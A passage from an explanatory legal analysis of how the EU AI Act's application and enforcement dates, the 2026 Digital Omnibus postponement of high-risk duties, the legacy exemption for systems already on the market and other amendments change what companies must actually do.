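# How amendments, delays and missing standards change what AI laws require in practice

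## When an AI law binds: entry into force, application and enforcement

AI laws put duties on the companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use artificial intelligence. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopted in June 2024. Several US states have passed narrower laws. A law's effective force is what it makes regulated parties do on a given date. This can differ considerably from what its text says, because legislators move dates and rewrite duties, technical standards arrive late, and authorities choose how strictly to enforce the law.

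### Three dates

A law enters into force on the date it becomes part of the legal order, often before anyone has to do anything. Each duty binds from its application date, and a single law may have several such dates. An authority may investigate and penalise breaches of a duty from its enforcement date.

According to Marcelin and Killmayer's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025), a note from the European Parliament's research service, the EU published the AI Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Under Article 113, the Act entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, 1 August 2024, but no company had a duty under it that day. The article set a general application date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions.

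The rules for general-purpose models (models usable for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots) have different dates for entry into force, application and enforcement. They entered into force with the rest of the EU AI Act on 1 August 2024. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, except that models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties applied, because of how Article 113 was drafted. It brings forward the chapters on models and penalties by a year, except for Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. Article 101 and the enforcement chapter kept the general date.

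For twelve months, model providers had legal duties but the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no power to fine them. During that time, providers of the most advanced models had to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce those models' risks, and its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, held technical talks with them. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the powers that followed cover requests for information, access to a model for testing, orders to reduce risk, fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission still tries talks first and expected this to change little in August 2026.

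### The parts of the AI Act

Article 3 of the Act defines two roles that recur throughout it. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a software firm that sells a credit-scoring tool is a provider, and the bank that scores applicants with it is a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces Article 3 with the later changes. The Act covers providers that supply the EU market, wherever they are headquartered.

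The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans the practices in the highest category, including social scoring, certain kinds of manipulation, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, eight of which were in the original text.

High-risk systems are legal to sell but carry the heaviest product duties. A system can be high-risk because of its use, if it matches one of the specific cases that Annex III lists under eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Examples include CV-sorting software and exam scoring. Being used in one of these areas is not enough, so a police force's scheduling software would have to match a listed case. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment.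 The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, keep logs, build in human oversight, assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and register it.

Transparency duties are much lighter. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. All other AI systems face almost no obligations, and the Commission estimated when drafting its proposal that they would make up 85% of AI systems.

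The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from these risk tiers, in a chapter that binds only providers. Every provider must document its model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

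The dates below come from the original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The last column shows when public authorities start supervision.

| Part of the Act | Who carries the duty | Original application date | Original enforcement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Providers of models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
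| Transparency duties | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Mainly providers, also deployers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Mainly providers, also deployers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |

The two high-risk rows no longer hold. An amending regulation of July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

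### Who fills in a general law

Legislators write in general terms and leave much of the detail to others. For example, Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but the numerical threshold is in the Commission's guidelines. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model just below that threshold may still qualify, and in exceptional cases one above it may not.

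The Act itself sets a second threshold, 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a model has the capabilities that bring systemic risk, though the provider may contest this. The European Commission can change that figure only through a delegated act, which is secondary law adopted under a power the legislature has given it, but it can revise the 10^23 figure by reissuing guidelines. Guidelines are not strictly binding. When the Commission published its guidelines on prohibited practices, it noted that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

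The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for high-risk systems. Once the Official Journal cites such a standard, anyone who follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. CEN and CENELEC did not finish the standards by the first deadline, 30 April 2025.

Member states appoint the authorities that supervise most AI systems and pass the national rules on penalties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office handles general-purpose models, systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle the rest, apart from AI used by the EU's own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees. Under *Article 101*, in the European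 Commission's official online text, the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase fines that the Commission has imposed on model providers.

The legislature can also amend its own law. An omnibus is a single act that amends several laws, or many provisions, at once. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and regulations on civil aviation and machinery, with the stated aim of simplification. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, some of which, those for listed high-risk uses, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU published the omnibus on 24 July. Under the twenty-day rule that the AI Act had followed, it would have taken effect on 13 August, eleven days after those duties began to apply. The legislature instead chose the third day after publication, "as a matter of urgency", so the postponement took effect on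 27 July, six days before the duties were due to apply.

A US state law takes a shorter route. The legislature passes a bill, the governor signs it, and the statute takes effect on a date usually set in its text. The state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, generally enforces it by suing in court. As a rule, no standards body is involved. Some statutes also require the attorney general or an agency to write detailed rules, a process known as rulemaking, and the rules can arrive after the duties begin to apply. California's consumer privacy statute of 2018 applied from 1 January 2020 but barred the attorney general from bringing cases until July of that year at the latest, while the office was still finishing its regulations. Federal law can also displace a state law, though not an EU regulation, through what American lawyers call pre-emption.

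### Five components of effective force

Effective force breaks down into five components, which can change independently of one another.

1. Coverage: which parties and which systems or models the law reaches. A narrower definition shrinks this without touching a single duty.
2. Duty: what those parties must do.
3. Timing: from when they must do it, including any exemption for products already on the market.
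4. Proof: how a party shows that it complies, for instance by following a standard, signing a code, passing an outside assessment or keeping its own file.
5. Enforcement: how likely it is that an authority or a claimant will act on a breach, and what that would cost.

Averaging the five would be a mistake, because a failure in one can make the others ineffective. For example, a demanding duty achieves almost nothing if it covers almost no systems.

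The fifth component is the hardest to observe, though part of it can be calculated. The fine for a model provider can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is EUR 15 million for any company with turnover below EUR 500 million. For a company with turnover of EUR 10 billion, it is EUR 300 million. If its managers think there is a one in fifty chance of a fine that size, the expected cost is EUR 6 million, and complying may well cost more. But an order to withdraw a model, or the publicity, could harm the company far more than the fine.

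The probability of enforcement depends partly on staffing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. This judgement about capacity gives little indication of how a short-staffed office would use its powers in a serious case.

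### Two test cases

A strict duty can apply before any authority can enforce it. The bans on certain AI practices were absolute and applied from 2 February 2025, with no grace period, to all systems regardless of when they reached the market. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* gave 2 August 2025 as the expected start of regulators' powers, and the chapter on penalties did start to apply then. But the chapter on market surveillance, which contains the tools for investigating, kept to the general date of application, and the Commission dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans began to apply.

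The bans had some effective force in that period, even though the fifth component alone would put it at zero. People affected by a banned system could ask a national court for an injunction, as Paul, Weiss pointed out, although the Act gives them no express right to damages. A company planning a product that would take two years to build also had little reason to include a banned practice, because authorities would be enforcing the ban by launch. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that data protection authorities had already acted against some of the banned practices under the EU's general data protection law, but that pressure comes from a different law and should not count towards the AI Act's force. The same analysis found that, a year after the bans took effect, the power to enforce them was scattered across many national authorities, so the arrival of an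 enforcement date does not by itself make enforcement likely.

The EU has something close to the opposite case, a voluntary code that every large company follows. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice on how model providers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign.

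The code is voluntary, signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect and giving no presumption of conformity. It still affects how providers show compliance and how the European Commission enforces the Act. In its *General FAQ* on the code, the Commission promises signatories that its supervision will focus on whether they keep to it. A provider that stays out, as Meta has, must show compliance some other way. The Commission expects such a provider to explain how its measures meet the Act's duties, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Article 101 also obliges the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

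Under the definition, the code has some effective force, but nearly all of it comes from the binding duties behind the code. If the legislature repealed those duties, every signatory could abandon the code without legal consequences. Some of what signatories do under the code also doesn't count toward that force, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed and would probably have kept up some of those practices without it. A count of signatures therefore overstates what the law has made companies do.

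## Postponed dates and systems already on the market

The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by sixteen months for listed uses (Annex III) and by twelve months for AI in regulated products (Annex I). The delay also reduced the number of systems covered, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties start.

### From a conditional start to fixed dates

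The process began on 19 November 2025 with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Under the proposal, the duties would start to apply after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts where standards are missing) and the Commission's own guidelines. The duties would apply to Annex III systems six months after the decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. They would apply to Annex I systems twelve months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest.

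The duties for an Annex III system would therefore have started six months after the decision or on 2 December 2027, whichever came first. A decision on 1 February 2027 would have started them on 1 August 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date, because the December date would have come first. For Annex I systems, the same would have been true of a decision after 2 August 2027.

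The European Parliament dropped the condition and turned the two backstops into the start dates. Its members wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes*, a report from SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The news site Hyperight reported 569 votes in favour in *EU's "Digital Omnibus" Passes*. Despite that headline, the vote settled only Parliament's negotiating position. The final law kept the fixed dates.

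| Rule | 2024 text | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
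| Machine-readable marking, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission's proposal left Parliament and the Council 256 days to act before the Annex III duties were due to start. If the omnibus had missed that date, anyone launching a new high-risk system afterwards would have had to comply without standards to follow. Negotiators for the two institutions reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). A motion against the approval by the right-wing Patriots for Europe group failed, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council then had to adopt the text formally. The regulation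 is dated 8 July, which left 25 days to publish it and bring it into force. Parliament's vote is weak evidence of support for the delay itself, because the package also contained a popular ban on AI "nudification" apps.

The August date lost much of its practical force before the law changed. From 7 May, providers faced a legal deadline that negotiators for both institutions had agreed to remove, so the main reason to finish the paperwork for August was that the deal might collapse. Companies that had waited had saved the money that others had already spent on preparing early.

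### What kept its date

The omnibus left most of the calendar alone:

- The bans on prohibited practices stayed in application. The omnibus added two, on sexual images of real people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.
- The dates for general-purpose models, including the start of enforcement, did not move.
- The duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes started on 2 August 2026 as planned.
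- The Commission kept its own duty to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, because the postponement leaves out Article 6(5).

The postponed rules are Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which cover how systems are classified, what requirements they must meet, and what providers, deployers and their suppliers must do. Section 5, on conformity assessment and registration, kept the general date of August 2026, but this has little practical effect because no system counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies. The postponed sections contain most of what a company selling AI software for hiring or lending would have had to do, even though most of the Act's provisions, by number, would start to apply on 2 August 2026, as Parliament noted when it announced the vote.

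Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. New systems had to do this from 2 August 2026, while systems already on the market had four more months, until 2 December 2026. (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026) gave the period as three months, though it printed the right end date.) That transition is now over, so all these systems must mark their output. By contrast, the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market has no end date for private users.

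### The case for delay

The legislature gave its reasons in recital 40 of the omnibus. Its argument has the following steps, the last of which is only implied.

1. The standards, guidance and national authorities on which the high-risk duties rely are late.
2. Without them, companies have no workable way to prove compliance.
3. Applying the duties anyway would raise the cost of compliance considerably.
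4. People would not gain enough extra protection to justify that cost.

Hardly anyone disputes that preparations are late. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reviewed the proposal in January. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) accepted that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective". Public bodies caused much of the delay, since national governments were slow to set up authorities and the Commission's guidance was incomplete. Although one could object that a legislature shouldn't reward failures by public bodies, companies have no control over those failures, and making them bear the consequences would not produce the standards any sooner.

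Most of the argument rests on the claim about proof. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider may show by other means that its system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses the provider assesses its own system, and only biometric systems can require an outside body. A maker of CV-sorting software could have prepared its own compliance file from the text of the Act. It would have risked an authority rejecting its reading of a requirement such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. That risk is a real drawback, though companies face similar uncertainty under many other laws.

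For some companies, however, a missing standard removes a legal option. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. If none exist, it has to find an outside body, and member states were late in designating those too. The claim that companies need standards to prove compliance is therefore strong for AI in products and for biometrics, but weaker for the self-assessed uses that make up the rest of Annex III. Annex III nevertheless received the longer postponement.

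There is little evidence on cost. The European Commission estimated that the whole proposal, including the delay, could save between EUR 297 million and EUR 433 million, which is less than one euro for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. The proposal also served a general target of cutting administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones, by 2029. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces this target to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

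The Commission prepared no impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. This is hard to accept, because Parliament soon chose a different option, fixed dates, and the EDPB and EDPS suggested postponing only some duties. The Commission did consult widely, receiving 718 responses in spring 2025, 513 in the autumn, and 106 from a panel of smaller firms. The responses are reasonable evidence that the rules burden companies, but such consultations are less suited to measuring what people lose when safeguards arrive late.

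The Commission's weakest claim is that its amendments would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they altered neither the range of regulated systems nor the requirements. At best, this is true only after the new dates. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool in 2027 can rely on data protection and discrimination law, but not on the AI Act's rules on logging, data quality or human oversight of high-risk systems. Employers can meet some of those duties without a technical standard, by appointing a trained person to oversee the tool and by keeping its logs.

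Digital rights groups, including the European network EDRi, attacked the wider omnibus package as a rollback of protections. The EDPB and EDPS objected more narrowly. Concerned about fundamental rights while AI was changing so fast, they asked the legislators to consider keeping the original dates for certain duties, such as transparency, and to make any delay as short as possible. The legislature shortened the transition for marking by two months but postponed the high-risk duties as a block. A defender of postponing them together would reply that a partial start invites each country to interpret the Act differently, a risk that recital 40 also mentions, and that many national authorities were not ready to supervise anything.

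Criticism also came from the opposite direction. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. More time is a sensible remedy for missing standards, though whether it works will depend on what arrives by late 2027. If the duties themselves are the problem, companies will only face the same burden later. Parliament's two lead negotiators also described the result differently from each other. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right EPP spoke of pressing "the pause button" and reducing red tape, while Michael McNamara of the liberal Renew group stressed legal certainty and preserving the Act's architecture. The omnibus also rewrote some duties, so Raposo's description is not quite fair, but the postponed requirements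 remain largely as the legislature wrote them in 2024.

Missing standards justify a delay for AI in products and for biometric systems. For the rest of Annex III, they justify a shorter or more selective delay, such as one in which the duties that need no standard start earlier.

### Who controls the start

The Commission's proposal would have let the Commission alone decide when the duties began, up to the backstop, without a vote by Parliament or the Council. It would have judged whether the support measures were "adequate", a term the proposal did not define, and would have written some of those measures itself. It could therefore have waited for the backstop to spare industry, or started the duties early by declaring its own guidelines sufficient.

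The condition would also have given companies no reason to finish the standards quickly. Standards committees draw much of their expertise from industry, so a slow committee would have postponed the duties of the firms whose staff sat on it, though it seems unlikely that many firms would have stalled one deliberately. With a fixed date, the same firms have reason to want the standards finished early, since following a cited standard gives them the presumption of conformity.

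A moveable deadline would also have made planning harder. Six months is short notice for redesigning a product, so a careful provider would have had to prepare for the earliest plausible date while a less careful one waited. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the EDPB and EDPS questioned whether such a deadline undermined legal certainty. The legislators removed that uncertainty by choosing the latest date the proposal allowed. Under the proposal, an early decision could have started the Annex III duties in the first half of 2027, which the enacted law rules out.

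A fixed date has its own weakness, because it applies whether or not anyone is ready. If the standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, companies will be in the same position as in the spring of 2026 and will ask for another postponement. Under Recital 40, the Commission is expected to have the support measures in place "in due time", but a recital creates no enforceable duty. The regulation does set deadlines for some documents. The Commission must publish guidelines on the overlap with product law by 1 August 2027. Guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

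A second postponement would need another act of the legislature. The first took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, even with broad agreement and a deadline pushing legislators to act quickly. At the same speed, the Commission would have to propose a further delay of the Annex III duties by late March 2027. A company that stops preparing now is betting on such a proposal. That is not absurd, since companies that bet on a delay in 2025 got one.

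### The legacy clause

The start date of the high-risk duties also determines which systems they cover. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system placed on the market before that date is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers operators, which under the Act include deployers as well as providers. A bank that keeps using a credit-scoring system it bought before the start date is therefore exempt, as is the seller.

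In the 2024 text the cut-off was 2 August 2026. The omnibus replaced that date with the day Chapter III starts to apply, so postponing the duties also postpones the cut-off. For Annex III systems it moved to 2 December 2027, a change that Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* identified in the proposal. For AI in products, the duties moved by one year but the cut-off moved by two, from August 2026 to August 2028, on the natural reading that each group's cut-off is its own start date. A medical imaging system launched in January 2027 would have had to comply from August 2027 under the old text. It is now exempt until its design changes significantly.

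Under Recital 39, the exemption applies to a "type and model" of system and depends on when the first unit reached the EU market. If a company sells one copy of an exam-monitoring system on 1 December 2027, it may keep selling that model for years without certification, as long as the design stays the same. A competitor that launches an equivalent product on 3 December must comply in full. Every provider therefore has a reason to launch before the cut-off, even to a single customer, and to finish any large redesign before then. The exemption applies only if the first unit was lawfully on the market, which excludes a system that broke other EU law from the start.

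The EDPB and EDPS also warned that postponing the duties would leave more high-risk systems permanently out of scope, according to Inside Privacy's *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion*. Reed Smith notes that in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, they objected to any exemption for systems already on the market. The case for an exemption is that some requirements are very hard to meet once a system has launched. A provider that kept no record of how it selected its training data in 2023 can't easily create one, and buyers that rely on a tool would suffer if the seller withdrew it. But a biased scoring system does the same harm whenever it was launched.

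Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. This date was already in the 2024 text, but some summaries of the omnibus present it as new because the omnibus reprints the whole paragraph to change the cut-off. The Commission's notes on Article 111 list only two changes, the one that follows from the new start dates and the transition for marking. Because the start date moved and the 2030 date did not, the period between them fell from 48 months to 32 for Annex III systems. A hiring tool sold to a ministry must therefore meet the requirements by August 2030, while the same tool sold only to private employers may never have to. A supplier with both kinds of customer will probably make the tool comply for all of them.

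### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical market has 100 high-risk systems under Annex III on sale in August 2026, companies add 10 more each month, and nobody withdraws one. If each system has a constant 5% monthly rate of significant redesign, the share still unchanged after *t* months is e^(−0.05*t*).

Under the old cut-off, only the original 100 systems could be exempt, and about 45 of them (100 × e^(−0.8)) would still be exempt sixteen months later, in December 2027. Under the new cut-off, all 260 systems on the market by then are exempt, including those that companies redesigned in the meantime, because only changes after the cut-off count.

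By December 2028 the market has grown to 380 systems. About 25 of them (7%) are exempt under the old date, and about 143 (260 × e^(−0.6), or 38%) are exempt under the new one. The postponement therefore leaves 118 more systems outside the high-risk rules a year after it ends. This difference halves about every fourteen months and falls below 10 systems roughly five years after December 2027.

The conditional start would have produced an intermediate result. If the Commission had issued its decision in December 2026, the duties would have begun in June 2027, and 200 systems would have been exempt instead of 260.

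The example leaves out the rush to launch before the cut-off, which would add exempt systems, and withdrawals, which would remove some. It also counts models rather than the companies using them, and thousands of companies may use a single exempt model.

### When an update ends the exemption

The result depends heavily on the 5% rate, and so on what counts as a significant change of design. The Act does not define the phrase, but Recital 177 of the 2024 text treats it as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines that term as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a substantial modification turns the product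 into a legally new system that needs a new conformity assessment.

The definition fits exempt systems badly. They never went through an initial conformity assessment under the Act, so every update counts as unforeseen and meets that half of the test. The other half is whether the change affects compliance, which can't be applied literally to a system that never had to comply. An authority would probably have to ask whether the change would have affected compliance if the requirements had applied.

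For systems that keep learning, providers already subject to the Act may describe expected changes in the initial assessment, and changes within that plan do not count as substantial. A provider relying on the legacy clause has no assessment in which to record such a plan. *Update Opacity* (2026) classifies changes that can matter for conformity, including new versions of software libraries, changes to data, new risk controls, and changes to how people understand and oversee the system. Ordinary maintenance of a commercial AI product can involve all of these within a year.

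For a CV-sorting tool, patching a security flaw in a software library almost certainly leaves the design unchanged. Extending the tool from ranking applicants to rejecting them automatically looks like a change of purpose and would very likely end the exemption. Retraining it every quarter on fresh applications is harder to classify, because the design stays the same while the rankings change. A tool built on another company's language model is harder still, because when that company replaces the model, the tool may behave quite differently although its provider has altered nothing. I expect that replacing the model would end the exemption, since it can affect accuracy and bias as much as a full rebuild, but the Act gives no clear answer.

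In the worked example, the result depends more on whether the reading is narrow or broad than on the start date. The table shows how many of the 380 systems would be exempt in December 2028 at three redesign rates.

| Monthly rate of significant redesign | What would count | Exempt under the old cut-off | Exempt under the new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Only rebuilds and changes of purpose | 76 | 231 |
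| 5% | The rate in the example above | 25 | 143 |
| 20% | Most updates that alter the system's behaviour | Fewer than 1 | 24 |

The exemption also affects how often providers redesign their systems. A provider that would lose it by making a large improvement has a reason to delay the improvement, even one that would make the system fairer or safer. But competition pushes providers to redesign. AI has been improving so quickly that a hiring tool that kept its 2027 design would soon look poor beside newer products, and most providers of software built on language models will probably redesign within a year or two. Exemptions will probably last longest for products that change slowly, such as medical devices and industrial equipment, where the same design can stay on sale for a decade.

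The provider first judges whether an update is significant, and has an interest in deciding that it is not. An authority may disagree, but only if it learns of the update, and it will not learn of it through registration if the provider regards the system as exempt. In November 2025 the European Commission said it was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. If these treat retraining and model swaps as significant, the Act would again cover many of the systems that the postponement exempted, without further amendment.

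## Amendments that change the duties themselves

The Digital Omnibus moves dates and rewrites duties in the same list of clauses. A reader can tell these changes apart by comparing what a company would have to do under the 2024 text and under the amended text on a day after every transition has ended, such as 1 January 2031. A duty that was only postponed will be the same under both. Any difference means the legislature has changed the duty, the range of systems it covers or the power to enforce it.

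The European Union's amending regulation makes more than a dozen changes to the duties themselves, not counting changes to dates, standards and codes of practice, and not all of them loosen the Act.

### AI literacy

Article 4 has bound every provider and deployer since 2 February 2025, whatever the risk of their systems. The 2024 text required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among the people who run and use AI for them. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have removed this duty from companies and told the Commission and member states to "encourage" literacy instead. Some summaries describe the duty as abolished, but that was only proposed.

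Under the enacted Article 4, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The duty is now to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. An employer that trains its recruiters to use a CV-sorting tool complies even if some of them learn little, while an employer that does nothing breaches either version. The measures must still fit the staff's knowledge and the people on whom the system is used, so a generic video may not be enough for officials who decide benefit claims. The data protection authorities had asked the legislators to keep a duty on companies, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*.

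The penalty for breaching Article 4 depends on who supervises the system. For most companies it is a matter of national law, because Article 99(4), which sets the fines for most breaches of the Act, does not list Article 4. Where the AI Office supervises the system, the new Article 75c lets it impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for a breach of any applicable provision. On paper, some of the largest AI companies therefore now face fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the weaker duty.

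### Relief for small mid-caps

Small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs) are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME). They have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most EUR 150 million or a balance sheet of at most EUR 129 million. The omnibus gives SMCs some of the concessions that the 2024 Act kept for SMEs, including a simplified form for technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept. It also lets most independent SMEs run a simplified quality management system, which the 2024 text allowed only for microenterprises.

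The larger change is to fines. The usual ceiling is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but for SMCs it is now the lower of the two. For an SMC with a turnover of EUR 100 million, the maximum fine for breaching a high-risk duty falls from EUR 15 million to EUR 3 million, and for giving an authority misleading information from EUR 7.5 million to EUR 1 million. The ceiling for using a banned practice is still EUR 35 million, because the enacted clause does not cover the bans. The Commission had proposed giving SMCs the same treatment on penalties as SMEs, which would have covered the bans too. The clause also omits Article 101, so an SMC of this size that provides a general-purpose model still faces fines of up to EUR 15 million.

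The maximum fine falls fivefold, but the expected fine probably falls by less, because fines must be proportionate and an authority would rarely have fined a company 15% of its annual turnover for a documentation failure. The weakness of the concession is that a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. A firm with 600 staff can supply hiring software to thousands of employers.

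### Safety components, machinery and Article 2(13)

Whether the high-risk rules cover AI in a regulated product depends largely on what counts as a safety component. Under the 2024 definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The omnibus defines "safety function" by the provider's intended purpose, so the component must be meant to prevent or reduce a risk. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things such as user assistance, performance, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) brings back into scope any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

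In a lift, for example, the definition covers software that controls when the doors close, whatever the provider calls its purpose, because a fault could injure someone. It does not cover software that chooses which car answers a call to shorten waiting times. Most of this only clarifies the 2024 text. Article 6(1b) does narrow it slightly, because it refers to health and safety but not to property, so a system whose failure could only damage a building may now fall outside the definition.

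Article 6(1c) removes a product from the high-risk category if it needs an outside assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. A connected heating controller with an AI overheating cut-off would no longer be high-risk if only its radio needed the assessment.

The omnibus's biggest change in coverage is to machinery. It moves the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly, to Section B, where almost none of them apply. The provider of an AI system that stops a factory robot when a person comes too close will follow the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for products begin to apply. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, logs,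 human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

The list does not include Article 26, which sets the duties of deployers. Under the 2024 text, a factory using such a robot would have had to assign a trained person to oversee it, keep its logs and inform the workers beforehand. Workplace safety law covers part of this, but the AI Act no longer will. The switch also depends on the Commission finishing the delegated acts on time. If they are late, the machine's AI will be subject only to the general machinery rules, a gap the legislature says it wants to avoid.

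For products that stay in Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027. These will specify where companies may apply less of the AI Act because product law already gives equal or higher protection. They can limit most of the requirements on systems and most of the duties of providers and suppliers, but not the duties of deployers. The product law must match each requirement being limited, and the limitation must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day could therefore remain uncertain until February 2028, six months before the product duties start.

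Article 2(13) can only loosen the Act, but it is not yet clear by how much. Medical device law already requires risk management and quality control, so the Commission can make a good case for limiting the Act's duties in those areas. The Commission would find it harder to show that product safety law matches the Act's rules on biased training data, because legislators wrote that law mainly to prevent injury.

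### Registration and sensitive data

Some AI systems are used for a purpose listed as high-risk but don't count as high-risk because they only do a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting files before a person reads them. The provider decides for itself whether a system qualifies and, under Article 49(2), must register it in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement and keep only an internal file that authorities could ask to see. According to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and proposed wording, this would significantly reduce the administrative burden.

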